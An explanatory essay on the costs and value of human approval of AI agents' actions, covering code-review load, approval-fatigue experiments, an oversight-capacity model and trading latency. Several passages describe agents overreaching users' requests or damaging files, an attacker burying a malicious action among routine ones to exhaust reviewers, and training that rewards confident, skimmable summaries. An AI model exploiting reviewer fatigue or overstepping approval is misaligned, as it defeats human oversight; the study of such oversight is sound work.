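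The common remedies affect the four costs differently:

| Remedy | Unread wait | Reading time | Wages per review | Interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders, or one named reviewer | Shorter | Same | Same | More |
| Clear summaries and test results | Shorter, as the queue moves faster | Shorter | Lower | Same |
| More reviewers | Shorter | Same | Higher if they are often idle | Fewer for each person |
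| More agents in parallel | Hidden at first, then longer | Same | Same | More |
| Answering requests in groups | Longer | Same or shorter | Same or lower | Fewer |
| Removing the approval gate | None | None | None | None |

### How fast a decision loses value

The cost of delay is the value of acting now minus the value of acting after the wait. An hour's wait can therefore cost a lot or nothing, depending on how fast the value of acting falls. The figures in the following examples are invented, but the way value changes over time in each is realistic.

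A trade that exploits a small price difference may be worth $50 now and nothing in ten seconds, once other traders have closed the gap. Waiting for approval loses the whole $50 whether it takes one minute or twenty, so a faster reviewer helps only if the answer comes within seconds.

In a live chat, a reply to a customer loses little value in the first minute or two, then loses it quickly as people give up, until it has none left. By email, the same reply might keep most of its value until the next morning.

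If a software feature would earn $2,400 a day, each hour of delay costs $100, so a twenty-minute review costs $33 and a 200-minute one costs $333. If the company releases software only on Thursdays, it makes no difference whether approval comes on Tuesday or Wednesday, but approval just after the cut-off costs a week's earnings, or $16,800.

A twenty-minute wait for approval almost never delays a drug's launch, because the trial has to follow patients for months or years anyway. If it did delay the launch, a drug that would earn $1 million a day would lose about $14,000, far more than the trade loses. A bad decision could also injure people, so review can prevent much more harm here than it can for the trade.

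Average waiting time can mislead when the harm from delay jumps at some point, such as a deadline. In the M/M/1 queue at five requests an hour, the average time to answer is one hour, but about 5% of requests take more than three. The owner can reduce the harm without extra labour by changing the order in which requests are reviewed. If one in five requests is urgent and the reviewer always takes urgent ones next, urgent requests get an answer in 20 minutes on average instead of 60, while the others take 70.

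Many uses of agents seem to tolerate delay. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) examined 20 deployed systems in detail and found only five that needed real-time responses. Seven involved human review at a relaxed pace, five ran in the background and three were mixed. Some systems collected requests and processed them hourly or overnight. People accepted an agent that took five minutes because a colleague would have taken more than ten times as long. Builders of voice systems, which have to keep up with conversation, named latency as their top challenge. But the agents of 2025 were slow, and firms may have picked uses where that didn't matter. Faster agents make it practical to automate more urgent work, where waiting for approval does more harm.

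## How much review work has grown with AI output

How much AI lengthens review queues depends on how much extra code it produces, how many people share the reviewing, and how many changes still go to a human reviewer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed record of all three inside one company.

### A company that set out to double its output

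The study doesn't name the company, which sells software to other businesses and has several hundred people in research and development. In June 2025 its chief technology officer emailed them a target of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer per month within a year. The company put no limit on what they could spend on AI tools. The study's records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, so the same people could be followed before and after they started using AI.

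The researchers used staggered difference-in-differences because early adopters were already far more productive than their colleagues, so comparing AI users with non-users would have been misleading. Suppose a developer opens 20 pull requests a month before first using AI and 25 afterwards, a rise of 25%. Over the same months, colleagues whose AI use didn't change open 10% more, perhaps because it was a busy season. The researchers would attribute only the remaining rise to AI, about 14% (1.25 ÷ 1.10). The method is called staggered because developers started using AI in different months, so each developer's change is measured from their own starting month.

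This method works only if the adopters' output would otherwise have followed the same path as their colleagues'. Their output was flat before they started using AI, which gives some support to that assumption. But if someone started using AI and decided to work harder in the same month, the estimated effect of AI would include the effect of the extra work.

Average output rose from 21.2 pull requests per active developer per month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, ten months after the email. Very little of the rise came with the announcement. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and then kept climbing. On the researchers' preferred estimate, it was 46% higher at the usage levels of April 2026. The rest of the doubling is a company-wide trend that the researchers can't attribute to AI with their method. The median pull request got longer, so developers don't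 seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

The evidence on review is weaker. He et al. found large changes in the company's review activity, but they compared it before and after without a control group, so the results include the effects of anything else that changed in those months.

| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
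| Median changed lines per pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share that a person approved without comment | about half | about half |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. Since output per developer also doubled, the number of developers opening pull requests must have grown by about half too. Reviewers therefore fell behind because each developer was producing twice as much, not because there were fewer reviewers per developer.

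"Load" here means pull requests submitted per reviewer, including those that no person reviewed. The total number of pull requests tripled while the share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, so the number that a person reviewed rose by a factor of about 2.4, or 1.6 per reviewer. The number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without comments. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. These reviewers were approving more changes, and longer ones, so they probably read each one less closely than before. A silent approval can still follow a close reading, because a reviewer may have nothing to add to a good change.

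Review was also slower for AI-written pull requests. The study compared them with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the mandate, the AI-written ones waited about 15% longer for a first human response and then took about 20% longer to be merged or closed. They drew about 9% more human comments but no more rounds of revision. They were also no less likely to get a human review, so the company doesn't seem to have cut human review specifically for AI-written code. Human review declined for all code, and by the end about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI authorship.

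Through 2025, the time within which 90% of the company's merged pull requests went from first commit to merge rose to a peak of about 66 hours, then fell in early 2026. For pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer, the same measure rose from about 63 hours before the surge to a peak of about 114, and in 2026 it was still above its earlier level, at around 73. The overall time fell because fewer pull requests went through this careful review, and late in the period the company began sending some through AI review and automatic approval.

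This is close to what the argument from Amdahl's law predicts, except that the company kept its approval gate, with humans approving about two-thirds of changes and software handling approval for many of the rest. He and colleagues regard the case as an upper bound on how much AI raises output, because budgets were unlimited and many repositories were new. In code begun before 2022, the gain was only about 12% and not statistically significant. Companies where AI adds less code should also see a smaller increase in review work.

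### What reviewers say about their own work

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 24 developers at a large multinational software company, most of them with heavy review loads, and a later survey of a random sample of people who had recently commented on pull requests there. The analysis used 2,590 survey responses from July and August 2026, and the median respondent spent six to ten hours a week reviewing.

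Of those asked, 56% found it harder to keep up with the volume and pace of review than before AI-assisted coding, while 22% found it easier. Reviewing less carefully than they wanted had become more common for 47% and less common for 19%. Pressure to review faster had increased for 42% and eased for 13%. One interviewee said that impatient code authors "want an approval, they don't want a review".

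Fewer people answered these questions than the headline sample size suggests. The survey had two branches, and the question about keeping up appeared only in the one that about 40% of respondents received. The question about thoroughness went to a random subset of that group, and questions asked this way each drew about 240 to 320 answers. Only 9% of the people invited took part, and overloaded reviewers may have been more likely to respond because they wanted to complain, or less likely because they were too busy. Still, a gap of 56 to 22 is unlikely to be due to sampling error.

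Besides the higher volume, 60% of respondents said oversized changes had become more common, while 13% said they had become less common. For authors who couldn't explain or justify their own change, the figures were 49% and 26%. Reviewing such a change takes longer because the reviewer has to work out what it is for before judging whether it works. Some interviewees described coaching an author's agent through the author, who passed the comments along without adding much.

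Some review problems became less common. Among respondents, 47% saw descriptions that lacked needed context less often and only 20% saw them more often, presumably because AI writes the descriptions. Respondents also saw mistakes repeated and comments ignored less often. The interviewees had complained about both, but Newman and colleagues had picked most of them for their heavy review loads, and many worked in old code where AI tools do worse. The burden probably falls unevenly, so an average across all developers would understate it for those who review the most.

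AI review was nearly universal at this company, where 82% of respondents had used AI to help with a review and 93% had seen a review bot comment on changes they were reviewing. Yet none of the researchers' four measures of AI review use was associated with less difficulty keeping up, and people who used it reported slightly more difficulty. The most likely reason is that swamped reviewers turn to AI for help. One interviewee built a review agent after realising that reviews could fill an eight-hour day. Most respondents thought that AI had made their reviews better (78%) and faster (68%), but reviewers could still struggle to keep up if the number of reviews keeps growing.

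Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, describes the same split from conversations across the industry. He says engineering directors began calling review the bottleneck around January 2026. He also hears of developers who approve a change whenever the AI reviewer raises no issues, while colleagues who still read everything feel overloaded. These are anecdotes, but they are consistent with the silent approvals in the logs.

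### A vendor's figures and the trouble with them

The most alarming figures come from Faros AI's *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026), which draws on two years of records from 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. It reports that the median time a pull request spends in review rose by 441.5%, to more than five times its earlier length. The median wait before a first review rose by 156.6%, and the number of pull requests merged without any review, by a person or an AI, rose by 31.3%.

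Faros AI sells analytics, so it benefits if managers worry about problems they can't see without its product. Its method is also much weaker than the one He and colleagues used for output. For each team, it compared the two quarters with the least AI use with the two quarters with the most. Because AI use rose almost everywhere, this largely compares earlier quarters with later ones, and a reorganisation or layoffs in between would count as an effect of AI. Faros AI also published only the measures that had a statistically significant correlation with AI use, so any that didn't change are missing.

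The published figures don't fit together well either. Incidents per pull request rose by 242.7%, while monthly incidents rose by 57.9%. If both figures described the same teams, they would be merging fewer than half as many pull requests as before, but Faros AI also reports that each developer merged 16.2% more. The percentages probably come from different sets of companies, or a few teams with extreme changes raise some of them. The direction may well be right, and He and colleagues also found slower review, but the exact figures deserve little weight.

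The figure on unreviewed merges may also miss reviews that happen outside the pull request. Treude and Baltes (2026) point out in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* that Faros AI calculates it from pull request records. If a developer reviews a change while talking to the agent that wrote it, and asks for corrections there, the pull request may carry no comment or approval. The change would then count as unreviewed, so the figure could keep rising even if somebody read every line.

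Their clearest example is Delta, a tool in which developers write, review and merge changes inside conversations with agents, without pull requests. Its maker, Zed, uses it for Delta's own code, and 33 people had committed 570 changes that way by mid-September 2026. But Zed introduced Delta in August, several months after Faros AI finished its analysis, and Treude and Baltes found nobody else who reported using such a replacement. Developers could already read an agent's changes in their own editor before opening a pull request, so some of the 31.3% may be hidden review, though how much is unknown. Even then, if the only reader is the person who asked for the change, the team has lost review by a second person.

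Faros AI also reports only the change, not the starting level. A 31.3% rise could take unreviewed merges from 5% of all merges to about 6.6%, or from 40% to about 52.5%. If the figure measures the number of unreviewed merges rather than their share, some of the rise reflects the growth in total merges. He and colleagues give both levels for their company, where the share of pull requests without human review rose from 11% to 32%.

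### Public repositories

GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, publishes the largest counts. Agents created 17 million pull requests there in March 2026, according to the notes to an interview with its chief operating officer on the podcast AI & I. Treude and Baltes also report more than 17 million a month, but date the figure to June. *Ninety Million Pull Requests*, a newsletter post by Basil's Workshop about an update from GitHub's chief technology officer, reports that merged pull requests of all kinds reached 90 million a month in the spring. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, reported from GitHub's annual conference that the monthly figure was 220 million by the end of October.

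The number of reviews didn't grow at that rate. Willison says Claude Code or Codex now opens the pull requests for most changes to his own projects, and he merges them. Each one adds to GitHub's total but takes only his own time. The counts show how fast the material that might need review is growing, and they set an upper limit on the number of merged changes that anyone could have reviewed.

Estimates of the agents' share vary with what counts as an agent's work. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) found agents named as co-authors on 2% of pull requests in a million open-source repositories in October 2025, and on 10% by May 2026. Faros AI puts the share below 1% in its companies, but counts only changes that an agent writes and submits without a person starting it. Amplifying, a website that tracks agents' marks on public pull requests, has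 counts that add up to about 142,000 pull requests on an average weekday between May and October 2026. The total is only 2.3% lower on a weekend day, so pull requests build up when reviewers take the weekend off.

In public projects, merging without review has become less common, the opposite of the trend in the company data. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, traced the histories of a sample of GitHub projects. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged pull requests written by agents had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for pull requests written by people. They interpret this to mean that projects were at first willing to merge agents' work unchecked, but later adopted normal practice.

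But the result depends on who counts as a reviewer. The only person who examined the change was the developer who had set the agent to work in 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, and the comparable figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. Agents' changes get more independent review than people's if the agent's developer counts as a reviewer, but less if that developer counts as the author. Agarwal and colleagues found both choices defensible and gave up on settling the question with pull request records alone. The same ambiguity affects any claim that human review is disappearing or recovering.

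Open-source maintainers have a different problem from company reviewers, because strangers can send them work. GitHub's *Q1 2026 Innovation Graph update* acknowledges that the rapid rise in contributions has strained several communities, and some projects have responded by limiting who may contribute. Treude and Baltes report that the maintainers of the Rust programming language counted 1,281 open pull requests. That is a large backlog, but estimating how long a contributor waits also requires knowing how many pull requests the project handles each day.

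More review time may also be wasted on changes that are never merged. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites Afroz and colleagues, who analyzed 294 repositories and estimated that the merge rate for one-time contributors was 18.18% lower than it would have been without AI-generated contributions.

This seems clearest in reports of security flaws. Jannis Leidel, announcing the closure of the open-source collective Jazzband in March 2026, wrote that the data-transfer tool curl had ended its rewards for such reports because fewer than 5% of them turned out to be real. Leidel's account of curl, quoted by Willison, is secondhand. At a rate of 5%, a maintainer reads twenty reports to find one flaw. The maintainer can't safely skim any of them, because the real one may describe a way for an attacker to get into millions of computers.

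### Reverts as a measure of lost review

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) fell slightly as human review declined. If human review had been stopping many bad changes, cutting it back should have let more of them through, and the obvious sign would have been a rise in reverts.

The share of pull requests without human review rose by 21 percentage points. If reviewers had been stopping ten revert-worthy errors in every hundred changes they looked at, and nothing had taken their place, reverts would have risen by about two percentage points, which He and colleagues would surely have noticed. So either human reviewers stopped fewer such errors, or something else, such as the AI reviewers, caught them instead. The revert figures can't show which explanation is right, and an owner would need to know that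 before deciding whether to drop AI review as well.

A smaller loss could easily go unnoticed. If reviewers had been stopping one revert-worthy error in every hundred changes, losing that protection on another 21% of changes would raise the share of changes reverted by only about 0.2 percentage points. The study's statistical model estimates that adopting AI lowered the share by 0.4 points and that the general shift after the mandate raised it by 0.3, with neither effect significant at the usual 5% level, so a 0.2-point rise would not stand out. It could still matter a good deal, because when an error costs $3,000, as in the earlier example, stopping one in every hundred changes saves twice what the reviewer costs.

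With three times as many pull requests and only a slightly lower share of them reverted, the company must have been undoing well over twice as many changes a month as before. The total matters as well as the rate, because shipping more working features doesn't help the customers who run into a broken one.

Developers often repair a bad change with another change instead of reverting it. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times at the usage levels of April 2026, while all pull requests grew 1.8 times. Some of the extra fixes may repair new AI-written code, and some may fix old bugs that nobody had found time for. He et al. found that within one or two weeks of an AI-written change, the same developer was no more likely to follow it with a bug fix in the same repository than with a new feature. This is mildly reassuring, but the check misses a fix by a colleague or a bug that surfaces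 after a month. The researchers conclude only that quality didn't suddenly drop, and say their measures miss defects, incidents and hard-to-maintain code.

Faros AI measures incidents, which are closer to the harm a company cares about, and finds the opposite, with more incidents and 28.7% more bugs per pull request. However, its study has a weaker design than the one with the cruder measure of quality. A company could learn more from its own records by exempting a random portion of low-risk changes from human review, then counting the incidents caused by reviewed and unreviewed changes over the following year.

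Reverts are even less informative about the other purposes of review. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 62% said their exchanges with authors felt less like mentoring than before, and 19% disagreed. One interviewee was reluctant to automate reviews fully because they were his main way of understanding what was happening in the product. If reviewers stop learning the code that way, they will be worse at judging later changes, and failure counts may not reflect this for years.

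## What reviewers catch when requests pile up

Revert rates can't show whether a human reviewer or something else caught an error. An experimenter can test the reviewer directly by planting a known error and recording whether the reviewer stops it. If reviewers rarely stop errors, their approval isn't worth even a short delay.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

The largest experiment of this kind appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a workspace built for the study and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the answer. (Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.)

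143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check, the second model in auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%) and worked equally well throughout the session.

The decline within a session fits approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. But fatigue explains only part of the result, since testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early on.

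Anthropic also counted the commands that only one of the two stopped, and the rest of this table follows from its totals.

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Together, the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. The testers caught 5% of the 116 commands that the check missed, below their overall rate of 13.6%, probably because those commands looked the most harmless.

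### How far the result carries

The testers were probably less careful than a programmer working on a live product, because the files weren't theirs and no customer would suffer. Knowing they were being evaluated should have made them more careful, but probably not enough to make up for the lack of stakes. The true rate in ordinary work could well be higher than 13.6%.

Anthropic doesn't say how many testers had already answered 50 requests, or whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point. If it often came late for people who clicked quickly, some of the late-session drop from 17% to 5% reflects differences between testers rather than fatigue.

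The experiment also tested only one type of error. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers who use coding agents why they step in. The most common reason, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction. Only 34% stepped in because of a risky or destructive command. A person may be much better at noticing that an agent is building the wrong thing, which Anthropic's figure doesn't measure.

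The 13.6% figure also doesn't measure how well people review code. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of respondents often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully read most or all of the agent's code. Developers who review pull requests carefully can evidently still be careless when approving commands, so 13.6% is a poor guess at what pull request review catches.

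Anthropic was also reporting on its own product, in the article announcing the automated check as the default. It didn't publish the list of dangerous commands, and the 89% depends heavily on which ones it chose. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant confirmation requests don't make people safe, but points out that the check still missed 11%. He wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that the check also defeats malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads.

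Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker than the experiment because users mostly chose their own approval mode. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But someone working on a live database may prefer to approve each command by hand because a mistake could do serious damage, and that would make manual approval look dangerous.

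Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for single actions, a much higher rate than for plans. The high rate alone doesn't show that users approve requests without checking them, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if one in a thousand were dangerous.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) found a very different result. In the experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for. People who approved each action separately stopped about 60% of those seven. An automated reviewer stopped about 54%, a difference that could easily be chance in a study of this size.

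Several differences could explain why Yan's participants did so much better than Anthropic's testers. They answered 18 requests rather than dozens. They had judged practice examples first, and it is easier to see what is wrong with an unwanted purchase than with a shell command. Perhaps most importantly, more than a third of the actions were bad, so people had a reason to keep looking. A reviewer who has seen 50 harmless requests in a row has correctly learned that checking rarely turns up a problem.

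Developers' own accounts don't settle which figure is closer to normal. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 practitioners about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 21% said they approve by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. Three-quarters said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If Anthropic's testers had done that, far more of them would presumably have noticed a clearly dangerous command. People may overrate their own care, and some direct evidence shows that they do.

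### Confident reviewers with only six tasks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with a coding agent to write the code. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic tests didn't catch. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functionality. Participants didn't have a long queue and could inspect the code for as long as they liked.

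They found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five. Time spent was a much better guide than confidence. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 on the others. Many seem to have thought the passing tests were enough. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found the same shortcut among working developers, who treated test results as a guarantee of correct code.

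So reviewers can miss most hidden errors even when requests don't pile up. Cutting the number of requests would prevent the misses caused by fatigue, but not those that happen because reviewers see no reason to look.

Participants fixed more hidden defects right after a visible failure, but the effect didn't last long. When a task with a hidden defect came straight after one where the tests had failed, they fixed 12 of 24 defects. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. These numbers are small, and the second comes from only six people. The effect of feedback may last longer. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had actually performed, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice could explain some of the increase.

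### A model of limited attention

If each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention, asking about more actions can let more danger through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this with a program, called a guard, that gives each action a risk score. Actions below some threshold run at once and the guard escalates the others, meaning that it sends them to a person. The chance that the person judges the ℓth request correctly is

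r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 requests. Reliability then falls by two percentage points per request, to 60% at the 45th and 20% at the 65th, where it stays.

Dangerous actions run unseen if the guard escalates too few, and they can also get through if it escalates so many that the reviewer stops reading. Turan ran the model on 125 coding-agent actions. With a capacity of 25, the best policy escalated 64% of them and let through 42% of the dangerous ones, whereas escalating everything let through 57%.

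An attacker can exploit the same weakness by burying one malicious action among harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, a guard that escalated 88% of routine actions let the attack succeed 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A guard that escalated 26% resisted the attack until there were about 100 harmless actions.

None of this measures real people. Turan assumed the fatigue curve, which guarantees that escalation does harm beyond some point. Turan alone decided which actions counted as dangerous. A language model playing three reviewers labelled the same actions as a check, and the three agreed only moderately.

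Turan also assumes a reviewer who starts out perfect, while Anthropic's testers caught 17% at their freshest. With reviewers like those testers, most of the danger that reaches them gets through at any escalation rate, so choosing the best rate helps only a little. But two-thirds of Turan's 125 actions were dangerous. In real work nearly all requests are harmless, so a decent guard could probably let many more of them skip review at little risk.

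### Clearer requests and faster reading

Many approval requests are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that user review contributed to the damage in 105. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request was uninformative because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

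Showing people everything isn't practical either. Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy* describes a team of five agents that had to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces lie farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and checking their work would have meant reading 7,230 words.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried to find a display between these extremes in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, using an agent that looks things up on the web. In the first, participants used the ordinary display, a long list of the agent's steps with summaries. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. Most often, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated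 it, and only half of the people affected noticed the estimate.

The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants caught wrong answers 39% of the time when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% of the time when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each type of summary was used with different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

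The researchers then put the list of requirements and assumptions into a new display, linked each item to its evidence, and tested the display against the old one. Each participant judged four answers with each display, and two of the four were wrong.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Time to identify a wrong answer correctly | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
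| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Accuracy rose by two correct judgements out of 48, which is not a meaningful difference. People found errors about 15% faster, but with 12 participants that result is uncertain too. The largest of the three effects was the increase in confidence among people who were wrong, but its confidence interval ranges from almost zero to very large.

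The new display put a green tick next to each requirement that the agent reported meeting. Reviewers saw a tick even when the agent's report was wrong, which may explain their misplaced confidence. A firm that measured only approval latency would count this display as an improvement because reviewers decided faster. It might then give them more to review, even though their decisions were no more accurate.

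### Whether overseeing wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues think the problem gets worse with time, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their point about lost skill goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" that the more a machine does, the less ready its operator is when it fails. Someone who approves an agent's actions needs expertise to judge each step, but does less and less of the work that built it.

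Mitchell and colleagues also describe how weak review could affect the agents themselves. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems partly on whether users approve of the results. If a tired reviewer approves a confident summary that is easy to skim, and developers treat that approval as a sign of good work, training will favour such summaries, which make the next reviewer even less careful. They present this as a risk and don't show that it has happened.

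The evidence for lasting damage to approvers is weaker than the evidence that they miss things. Anthropic's testers got worse within one session, which a break might fix, whereas lost skill would take months to appear and would need practice to recover. Dissanayake and colleagues found no link between people's experience with AI agents and how many hidden defects they fixed, but 36 people is too few to rule one out. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%, so if heavy use of agents does erode programming skill, reviewers should catch fewer defects.

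The remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose fall into six groups, and several go beyond adding friction, rotating staff and keeping up practice:

- Before seeing the agent's recommendation, reviewers write down their own view, so that it can't anchor them.
- Developers reserve requests for decisions that need human judgement, and software checks whatever doesn't.
- Employers plant known errors in the agent's output, and give a reviewer who misses them a break or more training.
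- They also watch for reviewers who spend less and less time on each request while approving just as many.
- Shifts and enforced breaks limit how long anyone reviews.
- The reviewer isn't someone who gains from approval, and has no target for output.

Most of these remedies require more time or wages, which owners are trying to save by removing review. Mitchell and colleagues concede that users may dislike systems that make them think harder, and that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance. They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, they argue, whereas an agent asks the person to authorise actions in a plan that is still unfolding. The distinction is fair, but they don't test whether any of the remedies help reviewers of agents catch a larger share of errors.

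### Dropping weak review or asking less often

Anthropic concludes that an automated check should answer most requests because human review is weak, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Mitchell and colleagues, Passi and Singh, and Turan conclude that people should get fewer requests and be better able to judge them. Both conclusions are consistent with all the figures above.

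Review can be worth its cost even at a low catch rate. The earlier request costs 28 cents to read, or $8.61 including lost concentration. Suppose one such request in a thousand is dangerous. If a reviewer catches 13.6% of dangerous commands, review is worth the reading time when the average dangerous command would do more than about $2,000 of damage. At a 5% catch rate, the threshold is about $5,600. Including lost concentration raises the threshold to about $63,000 at the 13.6% catch rate. Deleting a company's main database could easily cost more than that.

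These calculations compare review with no check at all. If Anthropic's automated check is already running, a reviewer who performs like its testers stops only six more commands in 1,053. The average dangerous command would then have to do about $49,000 of damage to justify the reading time alone, or about $1.5 million if lost concentration is also counted. For this type of error, the case for dropping the reviewer therefore depends at least as much on how well the automated check works as on how much the reviewer misses.

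The case for fewer requests depends on how much better reviewers do when they see fewer. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests in a day, one of them dangerous, and a reviewer who sees them all has a 5% chance of catching it. Now suppose a filter passes on only ten requests and includes the dangerous one 90% of the time. A reviewer who catches 17% of dangerous requests would stop it about 15% of the time, which is three times as often but still rarely. A reviewer who catches 60%, as people did in Yan's experiment, would stop it 54% of the time. But blocking all ten requests would stop it 90% of the time, so the reviewer would be useful mainly for letting the harmless ones through.

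Asking for approval less often can also lead people to stop fewer unwanted actions. Some of Yan's participants set standing rules to allow, forbid or ask about each kind of action. This cut the average number of requests from 18 to about 11, but these participants stopped only about 40% of the unwanted actions, compared with 60% for those who reviewed each action individually. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead under the rules, people had personally approved 133. Similarly, *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice among four ways of supervising agents affected how often people encountered problematic actions more reliably than it affected whether they corrected them.

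An employer could test the two conclusions by planting harmless copies of dangerous commands in developers' ordinary work. One group would review every request, a second would review only those the automated check was unsure about, each with a plain account of its effects, and a third would rely on the check alone. The planted errors should include misunderstandings of the task, because people may be better than the check at catching those. Reviewers would be worth keeping for the uncertain requests if the second group caught half of what the check missed, but their time would be more useful elsewhere if they caught one in twenty, as Anthropic's testers did.

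## Trading, where no person approves each order

High-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell within tiny fractions of a second, is the usual example of work where no firm could wait for human approval, and Gwern uses it too. In the early 2000s, people on trading floors and at desks still handled most trades, but trading in most kinds of investment is now almost entirely electronic. For some of these trades, waiting for a person's approval would mean losing the trade.

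### How long a price gap lasts

In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), Budish, Cramton and Shim studied a futures contract and a fund that follow the same American share index. When the price of the future rises, the fund is briefly too cheap, and a quick enough trader can sell the future, buy the fund and keep the difference. According to the Richmond Fed's *Research Spotlight*, the study found that the median price gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, while the gaps stayed equally profitable. A person needs about 200 milliseconds just to press a button when a light comes on, so human approval was already too slow for the typical gap in 2005.

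Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) later measured the races themselves in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*. They used 43 days of London Stock Exchange messages from autumn 2015, which the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) had obtained under its legal powers. These messages show both the winners and the losers of a race, whereas ordinary market records leave out orders that arrive too late. The researchers counted a race when at least two traders went for the same shares at the same price at almost the same moment, and at least one succeeded and one failed.

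In the median race, the winner beat the first loser by 46 microseconds (millionths of a second), and the most common margin was 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the losing message reached the exchange first, because the exchange's computers take slightly varying times to pass messages along. The main method counted only races with margins of up to 500 microseconds. Raising the limit to 3 milliseconds, which is still far too short for a person to react, roughly doubled the share of trading in races, from 22% to 44% for the hundred largest companies.

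A typical share in this group had 537 races a day, about one a minute, and the average race was worth about £2. A ten-second review would cost 28 cents in labour at the wage used earlier, which the firm could afford, but it would lose the race while waiting for approval.

Gwern's illustration, in which a person accounts for half the delay, greatly understates the person's share in trading. Aquilina and colleagues found that the fastest traders could respond to an update from the exchange in 29 microseconds. If a person then took 200 milliseconds to approve the order, the approval would account for about 99.99% of the delay.

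On the main estimate, though, 78% of trading in these shares took place outside races. A pension fund selling a large holding over a day can easily wait a minute for a colleague to check the order. The colleague can approve the total, but not each of the thousands of small sales that software then makes.

### Limits that people set and machines apply

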